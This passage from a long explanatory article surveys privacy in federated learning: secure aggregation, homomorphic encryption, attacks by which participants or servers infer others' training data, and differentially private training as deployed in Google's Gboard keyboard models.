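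When Cleo disappears, Ana and Ben send the server their shares of her secret key. The server rebuilds the key, computes the masks 4 and 9, and subtracts them from 21 to get 8.

This repair is risky because Cleo may just be slow. If her −15 arrives after the server has rebuilt her key, the server can remove both masks and read her update, −2. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending she had dropped out.

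Each participant therefore adds a private mask and splits the seed for that mask among the others in the same way. Suppose the private masks are 2 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 1 for Cleo, so that they send 18, 11 and −14. If Cleo's message comes too late, the server can still add back the 4 and 9 she subtracted, but this leaves −1, in which her private mask still hides her update. For each participant, the server must ask the others either for shares of the secret key, if the participant has dropped out, or for shares of the private seed, if the participant's update has arrived. Honest participants never give it both for the same person.

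#### How many must stay

If fewer than t participants remain to the end, the server cannot remove the masks or finish the round, and it learns nothing about the sum.

The threshold t must also be high enough to stop a server that lies about who has dropped out. To expose Cleo, such a server needs t shares of her secret key and t shares of her private seed, or 2t in all. It could try to collect both kinds by telling some participants that she had left and others that she had not. Each honest participant would give it only one share, but each participant working with the server would give it two. If c of the n participants are working with the server, it can collect at most n + c shares, so the attack fails if 2t is larger than n + c.

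With 1,000 participants and a threshold of 667, the protocol tolerates up to 333 participants who work with the server, and any sum the server learns includes at least 334 honest participants. It also tolerates up to 333 dropouts. Against a dishonest server, the protocol needs an extra round in which participants sign the list of survivors. It also needs a trusted directory of their keys, since otherwise the server could invent Ana and Ben and collect all of Cleo's shares itself.

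### What it costs

Bonawitz and colleagues wanted to send at most twice as much data as an unprotected update. With 1,024 participants, about a million parameters and 16 bits per parameter, their protocol sends 1.73 times as much. Most of the increase comes from the masked values, which need 26 bits each because the sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can be that long. Keys and shares account for the rest. With 16,384 participants and about 17 million parameters, the ratio is 1.98.

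Dropouts are a bigger problem because the server has to regenerate the masks between each missing participant and every survivor. With 1,000 participants, 100,000 parameters and no dropouts, each participant's computing took 1.7 seconds and the server's took 4.9 seconds. The server's time rose to 181 seconds with 10% dropouts and 414 seconds with 30%. These figures are for the version that assumes an honest-but-curious server. The model is also small compared with one of the digit networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, which had 1.7 million parameters.

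The number of pairs grows faster than the number of participants. A thousand participants form about 500,000 pairs, and 100,000 form about five billion. Later protocols therefore give each participant fewer partners or replace the pairwise masks altogether. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee of participants to add up the updates. Every other participant splits its update into secret shares and sends one to each committee member through the server, encrypted so that only that member can read it.

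This works because shares can be added. Ana might hide her 5 in the line 5 + 2x and send its values at x = 1 and x = 2, which are 7 and 9, to two committee members, one value to each. Ben hides his 3 in 3 + 4x and sends them 7 and 11. Each member adds the two values it receives, and they report 14 and 20 to the server. The line through those points is 8 + 6x, and its constant term, 8, is the sum of Ana's and Ben's numbers.

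For 100,000 participants and 100,000 parameters, Mehmood and colleagues report 65 seconds per round, compared with 298 seconds for OPA, the best earlier protocol they tested. They ran the calculations on a single machine and estimated transfer times from typical 5G speeds rather than testing on real phones. The committee of 830 also performs much of the work. With a million participants and a million parameters, each committee member would download over 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration. A larger committee could reduce this to about 269 megabytes, and the protocol would still be three times as fast as OPA. The privacy guarantee again assumes an honest-but-curious server and a limited number of dishonest participants.

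Using fewer exchanges can also mean sending more data. The protocol in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) makes an update about twelve times as large. No participants dropped out in its experiments, and the need to handle dropouts is the main reason the 2017 design is complex.

### Adding encrypted updates

Some forms of encryption allow arithmetic on numbers that remain encrypted. With additively homomorphic encryption, anyone can combine an encrypted 5 and an encrypted 3 into an encrypted 8 without the decryption key. In the Paillier scheme, for example, the number is in an exponent, so multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the original numbers.

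Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that uploads in the 2015 scheme could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. They added additively homomorphic encryption to the scheme. Participants encrypt their gradients, the server adds them to an encrypted copy of the model, and participants download and decrypt the result. The training is otherwise unchanged, so accuracy does not suffer. The server cannot read the model either, whereas under Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol it holds the model in readable form. Phong and Phuong regard the server's access to the model as a drawback when the model is valuable.

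A server that held the decryption key could read every update, so Phong and colleagues give the key to the participants, who all share it. But a single dishonest participant working with the server is then enough to expose everyone else's gradients, a weakness that Phong and Phuong acknowledge in their later paper. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) makes the same point about shared keys in general. *SenseCrypt* (2025) notes that a participant who can intercept messages can decrypt them without the server's help. It uses a separate key server that decrypts only the totals, but participants must then trust this server not to collude with the one that collects the updates.

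Threshold encryption removes the need for a single key holder. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a version in which each site keeps its own share of the secret key and all the sites must help to decrypt a total. One absent site can therefore block the result, which is easier to accept with a few hospitals than with thousands of phones. Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González (2026) report in *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* that threshold schemes in mainstream encryption libraries can become insecure when an attacker can see decrypted totals, as participants in joint training normally can. They examine adding a large amount of random noise during decryption as a remedy.

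### What hiding the updates promises

Bonawitz and colleagues consider an honest-but-curious server that pools everything it sees with any group of fewer than t participants. They prove that the server and this group learn nothing from the protocol's messages about the other participants' updates except the sum, assuming they cannot break the underlying cryptography.

The fewer honest people there are in that sum, the less the guarantee protects them. If Ben and Cleo tell the server their updates, it can calculate Ana's as 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. The theorem still holds, because the sum of "the others" is now just Ana's update.

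Even a sum over many honest participants can reveal one participant's data. A language model may have parameters that change only when a particular word appears in the training text. If only one person in the group typed that word, the total for those parameters is that person's own contribution. The sum does not show whose contribution it is, but the word could identify the person if it is an unusual name. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) observes that earlier work had not established how much the sum can reveal about one participant's data. Limiting this leak requires a separate protection, such as adding noise to the sum.

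The proof also covers only one round at a time. As *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) explains, a server that knows who took part in each round can compare the totals. If the sum is 6 in a round with Ana and 1 in the next round without her, her update was probably close to 5, provided that Ben's and Cleo's changed little. Over many rounds, the server can estimate each participant's average update. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) improves on this attack by estimating only the features of the updates that help answer the attacker's question. Because these comparisons depend on participants coming and going, they reveal little if the same hospitals take part in every round, or if each phone takes part only once.

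Hiding the updates also makes sabotage harder to detect. If a participant doubles its values, the total may not reveal it. Bonawitz and colleagues considered making participants prove that their values were within the allowed range, but with the methods of the time a single proof would have required more resources than the entire protocol.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the adding up of updates. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can bypass even a perfect protocol by manipulating the models it sends out. If there is only one data holder, the sum is that holder's update.

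## 2017–2019: what participants can learn about one another

Secure aggregation hides a participant's update from the server, but every participant still receives the new shared model each round. Anyone who joins can watch the model change and influence how it changes. Shokri and Shmatikov, who invented the 2015 scheme, assumed that participants might be curious but would not cheat. Over the next few years, three research groups, one including Shokri and another including Shmatikov, tested what a participant could find out about the others.

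### Drawing the victim's data from the shared model

The first attack uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator never receives a real image, but it learns from the discriminator's output until its images look real. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) compares the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's reactions.

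In joint training, the shared model can serve as the discriminator. Suppose the victim has images of 1s and 3s, while the attacker has only 1s and wants to know what the victim's 3s look like. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker joins as an ordinary participant and declares an extra label, "c". Training runs normally until the shared model is fairly accurate.
2. The attacker copies the shared model and adjusts a generator until the copy classifies the generated images as 3s.
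3. It labels these images "c", adds them to its own training data, trains and uploads its changes.
4. The victim downloads a model that now confuses 3s with "c". Training on real 3s corrects the mistake, and in the process the model picks up finer details of the victim's images.
5. The attacker improves its generator against the sharper model and repeats the cycle.

A generator can also learn without the false labels, but its images were visibly less clear in the experiments. The attacker seems to the other participants to follow the protocol throughout, but they have to accept a label for which only the attacker has data.

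Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on Shokri and Shmatikov's code. In the digit test, the victim held images of the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The attacker's generator produced recognisable copies of the victim's digits, even when both sides uploaded and downloaded only 10% of the parameters. A second test used 400 photographs of 40 people. Each of 40 honest participants held the photographs of one person, and the attacker, a forty-first participant, had no data but still obtained a good likeness of its victim's face. The paper presents these results as pictures, without a measure of similarity.

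The attack also worked when noise was added to the uploads, at privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter. This is weak evidence against differential privacy, because such budgets guarantee almost nothing even for a single parameter. At 0.01 per parameter, both the attack and the training failed. Hitaj and colleagues argue that the exact noise hardly matters, because the generator can learn whenever the model does. They saw good images once the model's accuracy reached about 80%. Other researchers had already trained an accurate digit classifier with a single-digit total ε, so the argument is plausible for stronger guarantees too, though Hitaj and colleagues did not test it there.

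Hitaj and colleagues conclude from this that joint training is worse than the central training it was meant to replace. In central training, only the company that collects the data can abuse it, whereas joint training lets any user attack any other without the company's help. A celebrity or politician might reasonably worry about that. Secure aggregation would not stop the attack, because the attacker needs only the shared model.

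The argument is based on the number of possible attackers and gives too little weight to what each one gets. A company that trains centrally has everybody's actual records, whereas the attacker here has generated images. Central training still leaves a risk from users if the company puts the finished model on their phones, because, as Hitaj and colleagues say, anyone with access to an accurate classifier can learn something about what its classes look like.

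### Prototypes or records?

The main objection is that the attack recovers what a class looks like, which may be very different from recovering an individual training record. Handwritten 3s look alike, and so do photographs of one person's face. A convincing 3 therefore resembles the victim's 3s whether or not the generator has learned anything specific to them. De Cristofaro points out that the attack was tested only on classes whose members look alike, and that there is no evidence it can tell a training image from another image of the same class. When researchers tried it on a model that classifies faces by gender, they got a generic female face, which did not show whether any particular woman was in the training data.

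That test comes from *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018). De Cristofaro co-wrote that paper, so the two criticisms are not independent. Melis and colleagues add that the attack requires one participant to hold all the training data for a class, and they knew of no real system that met this condition.

Hitaj and colleagues concede that their attack does not violate differential privacy, which protects individual records, and that some of its results may not be privacy violations at all. A generator trained against ordinary medical records would produce similar records, from which the attacker might learn nothing of interest. But if every record on the victim's device came from a cancer patient, the generated records would also describe cancer patients, and the attacker could learn what the real patients had in common.

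The critics' objection is weakest for the face test, where each class consists of one person. The class prototype is then a picture of that person, and it hardly matters to the person that the picture is not an exact copy. The objection seems right for most joint training, though. A keyboard model has no class for each user, and in a hospital model many hospitals contribute to classes such as "complication" and "no complication".

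In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024) later re-ran this attack and eight others that a server could use to reconstruct training data. They report that none of the attacks effectively recovered private data under realistic conditions, in which participants take many local training steps before sharing an update. The claim that joint training is "fundamentally broken" therefore seems too strong.

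### Which words were in the batch

Melis and colleagues looked for information that a model doesn't need to reveal. Their attacker is a participant that compares successive versions of the shared model and subtracts its own contribution, as hospital B did in the first worked example, to get the sum of everyone else's updates.

In models that process text, part of this sum is very easy to read. These models usually begin with an embedding, a table with one row of parameters for each word. The nonzero rows of the gradient show which words are in the batch, as with the word-count models that McMahan and colleagues had mentioned.

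Suppose the batch contains two short reviews, "knee pain gone" and "rude receptionist". To test whether the first review was in the training data, an attacker checks the batch's word list for its three words, finds them all and answers yes. The attacker would also answer yes for "receptionist gone", although that review is not in the batch. This membership test never misses a real member, but it produces more false positives as batches grow because their word lists get longer.

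In the experiments, the test became less reliable as batches grew. With 32 health-care reviews per batch, 92% of the attacker's "yes" answers were correct, but with 512 reviews only 62% were. The same test works for locations when each has its own row. For a model that guessed people's gender from the places they visited, the figure fell from 99% with 100 people per batch to 62% with 2,000. Federated averaging should weaken the test further, since each participant's update then covers its whole dataset.

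A smaller vocabulary also reduces the leak, but it makes the model less accurate. When Melis and colleagues cut the location model's vocabulary from 30,000 places to 1,000, the share of the attack's "yes" answers that were correct fell from 91% to 52%. But the model then guessed gender no better than chance. A model that judged whether student reviews were positive or negative lost only some of its accuracy when they cut its vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500, and the attack's success fell from 94% to 82%.

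### Facts the model was never meant to learn

Updates from training on photographs contain no list of words to read off, so Melis and colleagues trained a second model to interpret them. Suppose the participants are training a network to classify faces by gender, and the attacker wants to know whether the victim's photographs show people in sunglasses. The attacker collects photographs with and without sunglasses. In each round, it uses the current shared model to compute gradients on batches of each kind, which gives it labelled examples of updates. It then trains a classifier on these examples and applies it to the victim's real updates to infer whether they came from photographs with sunglasses. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average on an ordinary processor.

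This works because a network learns more than its task requires. A layer's gradient depends on the features that the layer detects in the batch, which may be unrelated to the task. *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, the researchers' summary on Princeton CITP's blog, describes a gender classifier whose upper layer separated men from women, while its lower layers had also learned to separate people by race.

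Melis and colleagues score the attack by the chance that it ranks a random batch with the property above a random batch without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With two participants and a gender classifier, the score was 1.0 for sunglasses and 0.94 for ordinary glasses. It was also 1.0 for whether the people in the batch were Black, which was almost uncorrelated with gender in the data. When the model was trained to predict the ratings in health-care reviews, the attack identified the type of doctor almost perfectly.

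The photographs in these batches either all had the property or all lacked it, which makes the task easier than it would usually be. In a harder test, the attacker looked for five specific people in the batches used to train a gender classifier. For three of them, the score was above 0.8 even when they appeared in only half of the photographs. Review authors were easier to detect than faces, with the score staying above 0.95 even when the author had written only 30% of the reviews in a batch.

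Sharing only part of each update, as in the 2015 scheme, reduced the leak but did not prevent it. When two participants training on student reviews exchanged only 10% of each update, the score for inferring the review author's home region fell from 0.93 to 0.84, and the score for inferring the author's gender fell from 0.93 to 0.90.

An attacker can train its local copy of the model to recognise the property alongside the shared task. Its uploads then push the shared model to separate data with the property from data without it, so the victim's later updates reveal more about the property. Melis and colleagues still call this attacker honest-but-curious, because it sends only correctly formed messages and the cryptographic definition does not restrict what a party trains on. A protocol that checks only whether participants follow its steps would not detect this attack.

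#### More participants, weaker signals

With more participants, the attacker sees the victim's update mixed with everyone else's. On the face tasks, the score was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more joined. Some review authors remained easy to identify with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

The tests of federated averaging had only three or five participants, and 80% of one participant's photographs showed the person the attacker was looking for. Even so, the attack detected two of the faces and missed two others. Melis and colleagues say it will fail whenever the model does not separate the relevant features, which an attacker cannot easily predict.

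A successful attacker may also not know whose data it has found, but timing can help. In one test, a participant with photographs of a certain person joined at round 250, and the attacker's score for that person jumped almost to 1 straight afterwards. If the attacker knows who joined then, it knows whose photographs they are. To train its classifier, the attacker needs other pictures of the same person, which a friend or colleague would have but a stranger might not.

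The attack is therefore a more serious threat to a few hospitals than to a million phones. None of the tests here used more than thirty participants, and the results on faces were already poor at that number.

### Following one record through many rounds

The word-list test for membership works only on models with embeddings. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, developed a more general test. Once training has lowered the loss on a record, that record's gradient is usually close to zero, while a record the model has never trained on tends to have a larger one. The attacker knows the parameters, so it can compute this gradient for any record it has.

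In joint training, an attacker can test a record against many versions of the model. Nasr and colleagues fed the record's gradients, losses and layer outputs from several rounds into an attack network, which estimated whether the record was in the training data. They also tried an active attack, in which the attacker changes the shared model to raise the loss on the record. The loss then falls quickly if another participant is training on that record and stays high if nobody is.

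The table shows the attack's accuracy, in per cent, with four participants. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would score 50.

| Data and network | Participant who only observes | Participant who interferes | Server that only observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, AlexNet | 73.1 | 76.3 | 85.1 |
| Small photographs, DenseNet | 72.2 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Texas hospital discharges | 62.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
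| Shopping records | 65.8 | 69.8 | 72.4 |

The server does better because it receives each participant's update separately. When it also cut its target off from the other participants' contributions, it reached 92.1% on the AlexNet photographs.

Later rounds reveal more than early ones. A server that observed five rounds between the 5th and the 25th was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for five rounds between the 100th and the 300th. Nasr and colleagues explain that a network first learns what its data have in common and memorises the unusual records only later.

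As with property inference, the attack weakens when more people take part. For an observing participant on the AlexNet photographs, accuracy was 89.0% with two participants, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. (The 73.1% in the table is for what appears to be the same test with four participants, so differences of a few points may not mean much.)

Two features of the experiments favour the attacker. First, AlexNet memorises a lot. A finished version classified 99% of its training photographs correctly but only 44% of new ones. Second, the attack network learned from records already known to be members. In the hospital test it had 4,000 of these, while each participant held 8,000 records. A version of the attack that needs no known members was only two percentage points less accurate on hospital data, but Nasr and colleagues tested it on finished models, not during joint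 training.

### How well membership inference works now

An attack with 73% accuracy can be nearly useless to an attacker if few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose the attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in a hospital's training data. An attack that is right 73% of the time for members and non-members alike would flag 73 of the 100 members, but also wrongly flag 2,673 people who are not in the data. Recent papers therefore also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most one non-member in a thousand.

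*United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks that follow the model over many rounds, some designed for a server and some for a participant. Ten participants trained an image classifier without any defence. The attacks' chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. At the strict false-alarm rate, they found between 2% and 12% of the members. On the list of 10,000 people, the best attack would name 12 members and about 10 others. This is far more useful than the 73% attack, even though it misses most of the members.

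The attack that scored 0.89 needs individual participants' models, which normally only the server receives. When Bai and colleagues ran it on a group's combined model, its score dropped to 0.70 and it found no members at the strict rate. A much simpler method, which tracks the loss on a record from round to round, still found 13% of members. A participant can use this method with only the shared models it already receives.

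Uneven data made the problem much worse. One attack found 13% of members when participants had similar mixes of images and 76% when the mixes were very different. Hospitals are probably closer to the second case, so results from evenly divided data may understate their risk.

Small datasets with many measurements per record are also vulnerable. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack entered in a 2025 NIST contest. Four participants trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants, and the attacker had at most 95 possibly relevant records for any participant. The attacker was the server, working with one dishonest participant, and it saw only the models' outputs. The attack ranked first against models trained without noise and against models with a record-level ε of 200. It could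 still detect membership in the second case, as expected with so large a privacy budget.

### Why hiding each record does not hide the dataset

Record-level differential privacy limits membership inference but not the property attacks, because a property can depend on hundreds of records at once.

Suppose a hospital publishes the share of its 1,000 patients who have a certain disease. One patient can change that share by about 0.1 percentage points, so noise with an average size of 0.1 points is enough for ε = 1. As designed, the noise prevents anyone from learning much about any single patient. But if the true share is 30%, the published figure will almost certainly be close to 30%, so a rival hospital or an insurer can still learn the hospital's approximate rate.

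Updates behave in the same way. If a participant has 600 photographs and 480 of them show the same person, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each photograph becomes ε = 480 for that person's presence in the dataset. Averaging over many records makes this worse because it shrinks the influence of each photograph but preserves the pattern the photographs share. The GAN attack works despite record-level noise for a similar reason. A useful model has to learn what a class looks like, and that depends on all of the class's images.

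Hitaj et al. and Melis et al. both conclude that the noise would have to hide all of a participant's data. When Melis et al. added this much noise while training a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, the model failed to learn.

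## From 2017: noise that hides a whole participant

However, with thousands of participants in each round, a model can learn even when the noise hides all of any one participant's data. Google now trains its phone keyboard this way.

### Noisy gradient descent

The method began with data held in one place. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, by Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google, changes each step of ordinary gradient descent:

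1. Include each record in the batch with a small probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each included record.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and take the step.

A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of 1 shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way. After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than C. Even before the noise, clipping distorts the average because it reduces the influence of the records on which the model is most wrong. In the example with two hospitals, a limit of 4 turns the gradients −16 and −2 into −4 and −2, and their average shrinks from −9 to −3.

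Choosing the records at random greatly reduces the privacy loss. Abadi and colleagues also introduced the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound on the total loss over many steps. For 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, it gives a total ε of 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

On handwritten digits, the researchers reached 90% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and 95% at ε = 2, against about 98% without noise. On small colour photographs, accuracy was 73% at ε = 8 and 80% without noise, although most of the network was already trained on a similar dataset that the researchers treated as public. The gap has not closed since. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 60% on the same photographs for ε near 1, while ordinary training exceeds 99%.

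### From records to participants

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied the same idea to federated averaging. Each chosen participant trains on its own data and computes its update Δ as usual. It then clips the whole update to a length of at most S:

clipped Δ = Δ·min(1, S/length of Δ)

The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zS to every entry, and divides by n, the expected number of participants in the round. A person who typed a password once gets the same protection as one who typed it a thousand times, because neither can move the sum by more than S. If the server divided by the actual number of participants instead of a fixed n, one more participant would change everyone else's weight, and the proven limit on that participant's influence would double.

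The noise in each entry of the average is zS/n. With S = z = 1, that is 0.001 for 1,000 participants and 0.2 for five. S limits the length of the entire update, but every parameter gets its own noise. In a network with a million parameters, the noise therefore has a total length of about 1 for 1,000 participants and 200 for five, while the average update is never longer than 1.

A network can learn even when the noise is as large as the update, because the noise points in a new random direction each round while the updates keep pointing roughly the same way. If the updates never changed, five participants would need about 40,000 rounds to reach the signal-to-noise ratio that 1,000 participants get in one round. Each round would also use up some of the privacy budget.

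McMahan and colleagues tested the method on next-word prediction, using a public dataset with text from 763,430 users. All the runs with noise used z = 1. The accuracies are estimates from models trained with the same noise per parameter.

| Users per round | Noise per parameter | ε (δ = 10⁻⁹) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | no guarantee | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 0.003 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
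| 1,250 | 0.012 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

At ε = 4.6 the loss of accuracy was negligible, but the private run needed about 60 times as much computing because it used many more people per round. McMahan and colleagues calculate that the same run on 100 million users would have an ε of 1.2. A bigger population lowers ε because each person is less likely to be in any given round. Taking more people per round from the same population raises ε. With a million users, z = 1 and 10,000 rounds, ε is 1.39 if each round takes 1,000 people and 8.49 if it takes 10,000.

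### Who adds the noise

In this design the server sees the updates and adds the noise, so participants must trust it to add the noise and to keep the original updates private. If each participant instead adds the full noise before uploading, nobody has to trust the server. But the average then contains n separate pieces of noise, which only partly cancel. The noise in the average is zS/√n, which for 1,000 participants is about 32 times as much as before.

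Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each participant adds only a small share of the noise, with standard deviation zS/√n. The sum of the shares has standard deviation zS, the same as the noise the server would have added.

| Who adds the noise (S = z = 1) | Noise in the average, 1,000 participants | Noise in the average, 5 participants | Whom participants must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
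| The server | 0.001 | 0.2 | The server |
| Each participant, in full | 0.032 | 0.45 | Nobody else |
| Each participant, one share | 0.001 | 0.2 | The masking protocol and enough other participants |

One share of noise hides very little by itself, so privacy depends on the masks working and on the other participants adding their shares. If half of them secretly leave theirs out, or tell the server what they added, the effective noise falls to 71% of the planned amount. A protocol can allow for this by making every share larger.

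Masking also complicates the proof because participants have to scale their clipped updates and round them to whole numbers, and rounding can make an update slightly longer than the limit S. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the extra length and uses the larger limit to calculate the privacy loss. In this system, secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but participants still rely on the server to add all the noise that makes the total private.

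### Noise that later rounds take back

The small ε values in the 2017 experiment depend on choosing users at random with equal probability. This is very difficult with phones, because the server can choose only from those that are charging and on Wi-Fi at that moment. According to Xu and colleagues, Google had trained production keyboard models with the 2017 method by 2020 and tested them for memorised text, but could not state a formal privacy guarantee.

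Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, avoided this problem with an algorithm called DP-FTRL, whose guarantee holds whatever order the data arrive in. It uses the fact that the model after any round depends on the total of the updates so far. If each round adds fresh noise, the total after 1,023 rounds contains 1,023 pieces of noise, with a combined standard deviation about 32 times that of one piece.

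DP-FTRL adds noise to sums over blocks of rounds. For eight rounds, the blocks are the single rounds, the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, and the whole run. The total after round 7 is the sum of block 1–4, block 5–6 and round 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of the seven it would have if noise were added to each round separately.

However, each update now affects several blocks. An update from round 7 is part of four blocks, so the noise on each block has to be √4 = 2 times as large. Over eight rounds, this makes DP-FTRL slightly worse than fresh noise. But over 1,023 rounds, each update is part of at most 11 blocks and each total needs at most 10 blocks, so the noise in the total is at most √11·√10, or about 10.5 times a single piece, which is about a third of what fresh noise would give.

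From one round to the next, the new noise removes some of the old. Moving from round 3 to round 4, for example, the server drops the noise on block 1–2 and round 3 and puts in the noise on block 1–4. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, describe the general form. Let G list the updates, one row per round, and let A be the matrix that turns them into running totals. The designer splits A into a product BC and releases

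B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ

where Z is independent noise. C determines how widely one update spreads, and therefore how much noise Z must contain. B determines how much of that noise reaches each total. The blocks of DP-FTRL are one way of splitting A, and later methods search for better ones.

Over four rounds, adding fresh noise of size 1 in each round puts noise of size √4 = 2 in the final total. Each round can also subtract half of the fresh noise from the previous round, an eighth of that from two rounds earlier and a sixteenth of that from three rounds earlier. The fresh noise then has to be 22% larger for the same privacy guarantee, but the noise in the final total falls to 1.49. Google's newer keyboard models use a version of this method called BLT, which keeps only a few running summaries of past noise in memory.

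These methods replace random sampling with a limit on how often a phone takes part and a minimum number of rounds in between. If the same phone contributes to a block twice, it can move the sum twice as far. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked this in part of the first published version of their paper and had to correct the proof and three sets of experiments. After the correction, DP-FTRL still beat noisy gradient descent at large ε, but for long training runs it needed a higher ε to do so than first reported.

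### Keyboards on millions of phones

In 2022 Google used DP-FTRL to train the model that suggests the next word to people typing Spanish on Gboard, its phone keyboard. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* describes this model as, to the company's knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data and announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty Gboard models, and Google had begun requiring differential privacy for all future ones.

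Google states its budgets in a unit called ρ, which adds up over rounds more neatly than ε. One release with noise multiplier z costs ρ = 1/(2z²), and a total of ρ implies an ε of at most

ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ))

The models from Xu and colleagues had ρ between 0.25 and 1.86. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a more exact calculation gives ε = 4.49 and ε = 13.69 for the two ends of that range. Each round used at least 6,500 phones and z = 7, so the noise in each entry of the average was about 0.001 times S, as in the example with 1,000 participants. The table lists some next-word models and how much more accurate they were in live tests than the models they replaced.

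| Language | Phones (estimate) | Most rounds for one phone | ρ | Change in accuracy | Replaced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 4 | 0.48 | +12.49% | Word-sequence counts |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.86 | +7.82% | Word-sequence counts |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 3 | 0.35 | +0.48% | Private network from 2022 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3 | 0.45 | +0.29% | Network without noise |
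| English (US), with secure aggregation | 15 million | 2 | 0.25 | +0.15% | Network without noise |

The large gains in the first two rows come from replacing simple counting with a neural network, so they are weak evidence of how much privacy protection reduces quality. The last two rows are a better test. In those, the private models did about as well as the ones without noise, though US users picked the new model's suggestions 0.3% less often. Portugal has the weakest guarantee because it has the fewest phones, and the server had to use some of them up to eight times. In Spain, ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35 mainly because a timer made phones wait six days between rounds instead of one.

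Before private training began, Xu and colleagues also trained their models on public web pages, which saved about 1,000 rounds.

*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) reports that privacy rules had limited the developers of SwiftKey, another phone keyboard, to typing data from 2018 or earlier, and that training with noise for differential privacy let them use more recent text.

Google's latest system departs from the original idea of joint training because phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Google's servers then train the model inside enclaves, hardware-protected areas whose contents the operator is not supposed to read, so the system's privacy depends on the enclaves. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it introduced in 2024 that is based on who controls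 the data and no longer on where the computing happens.

When all the data is in place before training, the server can plan when to use each phone's contribution. For a Japanese model, the old system had 35.5 million phones available over 38 days but used only 8.5 million. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. For an English model after 5,000 rounds, one phone could have contributed eight times under the old system but only three times under the new one. The new system therefore needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 for the same ρ of 0.232, down from 9.54.

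In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model with ρ = 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model, which had ρ = 0.641. The new model trained in three weeks, compared with two months for the production model. Daly and colleagues describe its privacy budget as three times smaller, but ε fell by less, from roughly 7.5 to 4.2 using the 2023 conversion. These networks are still small, with up to 10 million parameters.

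### What a published ε leaves out

Xu and colleagues are unusually clear that their guarantee assumes Google adds the noise correctly, which outsiders could not check in 2023. Daly and colleagues have since published the server's training program, and the enclave system is meant to ensure that only this program can read the uploads.

Each of the 2023 figures also covers only one training run, leaving out the runs engineers used to tune settings and the tests they used to choose the final version. A phone that helps train several models uses up privacy budget for each. The German next-word model has ρ = 0.48, and a second German model that ranks candidate words has ρ = 0.89. Someone whose phone contributed to both has a total ρ of 1.37, or an ε of about 11.5.

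The guarantee applies to each phone, not each person, so someone who types on two phones has roughly twice the stated ε, while people who share a phone are better protected than the stated ε suggests. The guarantee covers every intermediate model, including those the server sends to other phones. A phone that does not follow the protocol weakens the guarantee only for its owner.

Participant-level privacy also does not hide what many participants have in common. If thousands of employees of one company type the name of an unreleased product, the model may learn it, because removing any one employee's data would barely change the model.

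### Testing the promise

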